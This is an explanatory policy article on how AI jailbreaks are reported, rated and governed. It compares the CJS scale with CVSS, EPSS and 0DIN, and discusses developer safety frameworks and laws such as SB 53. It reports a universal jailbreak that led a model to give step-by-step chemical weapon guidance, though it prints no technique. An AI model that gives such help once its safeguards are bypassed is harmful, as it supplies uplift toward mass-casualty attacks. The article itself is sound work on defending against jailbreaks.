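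Many jailbreaks may never reach a rater. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report one. For biological, chemical and nuclear topics, both companies require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement, but it doesn't pay. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

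CNAS would have the government do the rating. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try them on models from across the industry, and then choose a response, from a patch to a shutdown. Testing variants would have addressed the main gap in the evidence about Fable. CNAS's axes are similar to Anthropic's, except that its "depth" axis measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. The CJS scale does not rate this separately, although in AISI's tests of Fable 5 a jailbreak for single answers took hours and extending it to multi-step work by agents took days.

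A government rater would have interests too. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, so in a similar dispute it would be judging a case to which its own department was a party. Resilient Cyber suggests using a standards body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is already drafting a scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

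### What happened with scores for software flaws

The CJS scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, the base part of the score covers the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and for every user. Separate parts cover changing threats and the circumstances of a particular organisation.

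Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* (2021) reported that Log4Shell got the maximum CVSS score of 10. A jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw now rates CJS-0. The ratings are consistent because the flaw is still as dangerous as ever on an unpatched computer, but a model that points it out adds nothing to what a free scanner can do.

Resilient Cyber's main warning comes from how organisations used CVSS. They assumed they had to fix high-scoring flaws first, though the score did not show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach it. Research cited in the article found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A later system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS with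 a method that considers more context.

By the same reasoning, Resilient Cyber says, jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent that can change a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. This objection is strongest when the jailbroken agent works inside the victim's organisation. It is weaker for someone like Ben, who asks for help in a chat window and does the harm elsewhere. For him, the relevant context is what he already knows and what other tools he has, which the CJS scale is at least meant to measure.

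0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier rating system, doesn't compare jailbreaks with a baseline in this way. Its factors include how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, how many forbidden subjects it works on, and how detailed, correct and plausible the answers are. A jailbreak could score well on all of these and still produce only information found in a library. But 0DIN counts the number of companies affected, which Anthropic's axes don't. That number matters because if a jailbreak works on five companies' models, a patch by one company leaves the other four vulnerable.

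### How frameworks and laws word the target

Developers' safety frameworks are mostly based on uplift. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, and an earlier version of METR's comparison found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. A company tests what its model can do and has to add safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, this requirement applies when a system could enable serious harm without those safeguards.

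Once a model has passed the threshold, companies often use jailbreaks to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which reliably elicit detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a domain. These are easier to test for than uplift, because a red team either finds one or doesn't. But this approach assumes that stopping universal jailbreaks removes most of the uplift, which is plausible for a novice who needs hundreds of answers but doubtful for an expert who needs only a few.

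Thresholds are hard to set in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum points out that what counts as an advanced capability today may be common defensive practice later, so the baseline for a threshold shifts over time, as it does for the CJS scale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear authority to decide. Without a quantitative threshold, a company can always conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

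The main laws also refer to enabling serious harm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers models that significantly lower the barriers to chemical, biological or cyber attacks or significantly increase their impact. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers catastrophic risks such as expert-level help with a weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. METR (2025) combined the two into a template that companies can adapt, but warned that following it would not necessarily reduce risks to an acceptable level.

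SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A company therefore can't excuse its model's help by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help, whereas that kind of comparison lowers a jailbreak's rating to CJS-0.

These documents set duties for companies but don't specify when a jailbreak justifies switching a model off, so none of them would have settled what the Commerce Department should do on 12 June. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government does for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Independent examiners would then check the companies from inside. This would settle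 who decides how dangerous a model is, but a model's hazard level would not determine how serious a particular jailbreak of it was.

Developers have moved towards a shared scale since July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system, which rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Anthropic already describes jailbreaks by severity in public, as when it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. No government appears to have adopted either scale by early December 2026. There also seems to be no published test of whether different raters agree. A simple test would be to give the same ten jailbreaks to a developer, a government team and an outside group, and compare the levels they assign.
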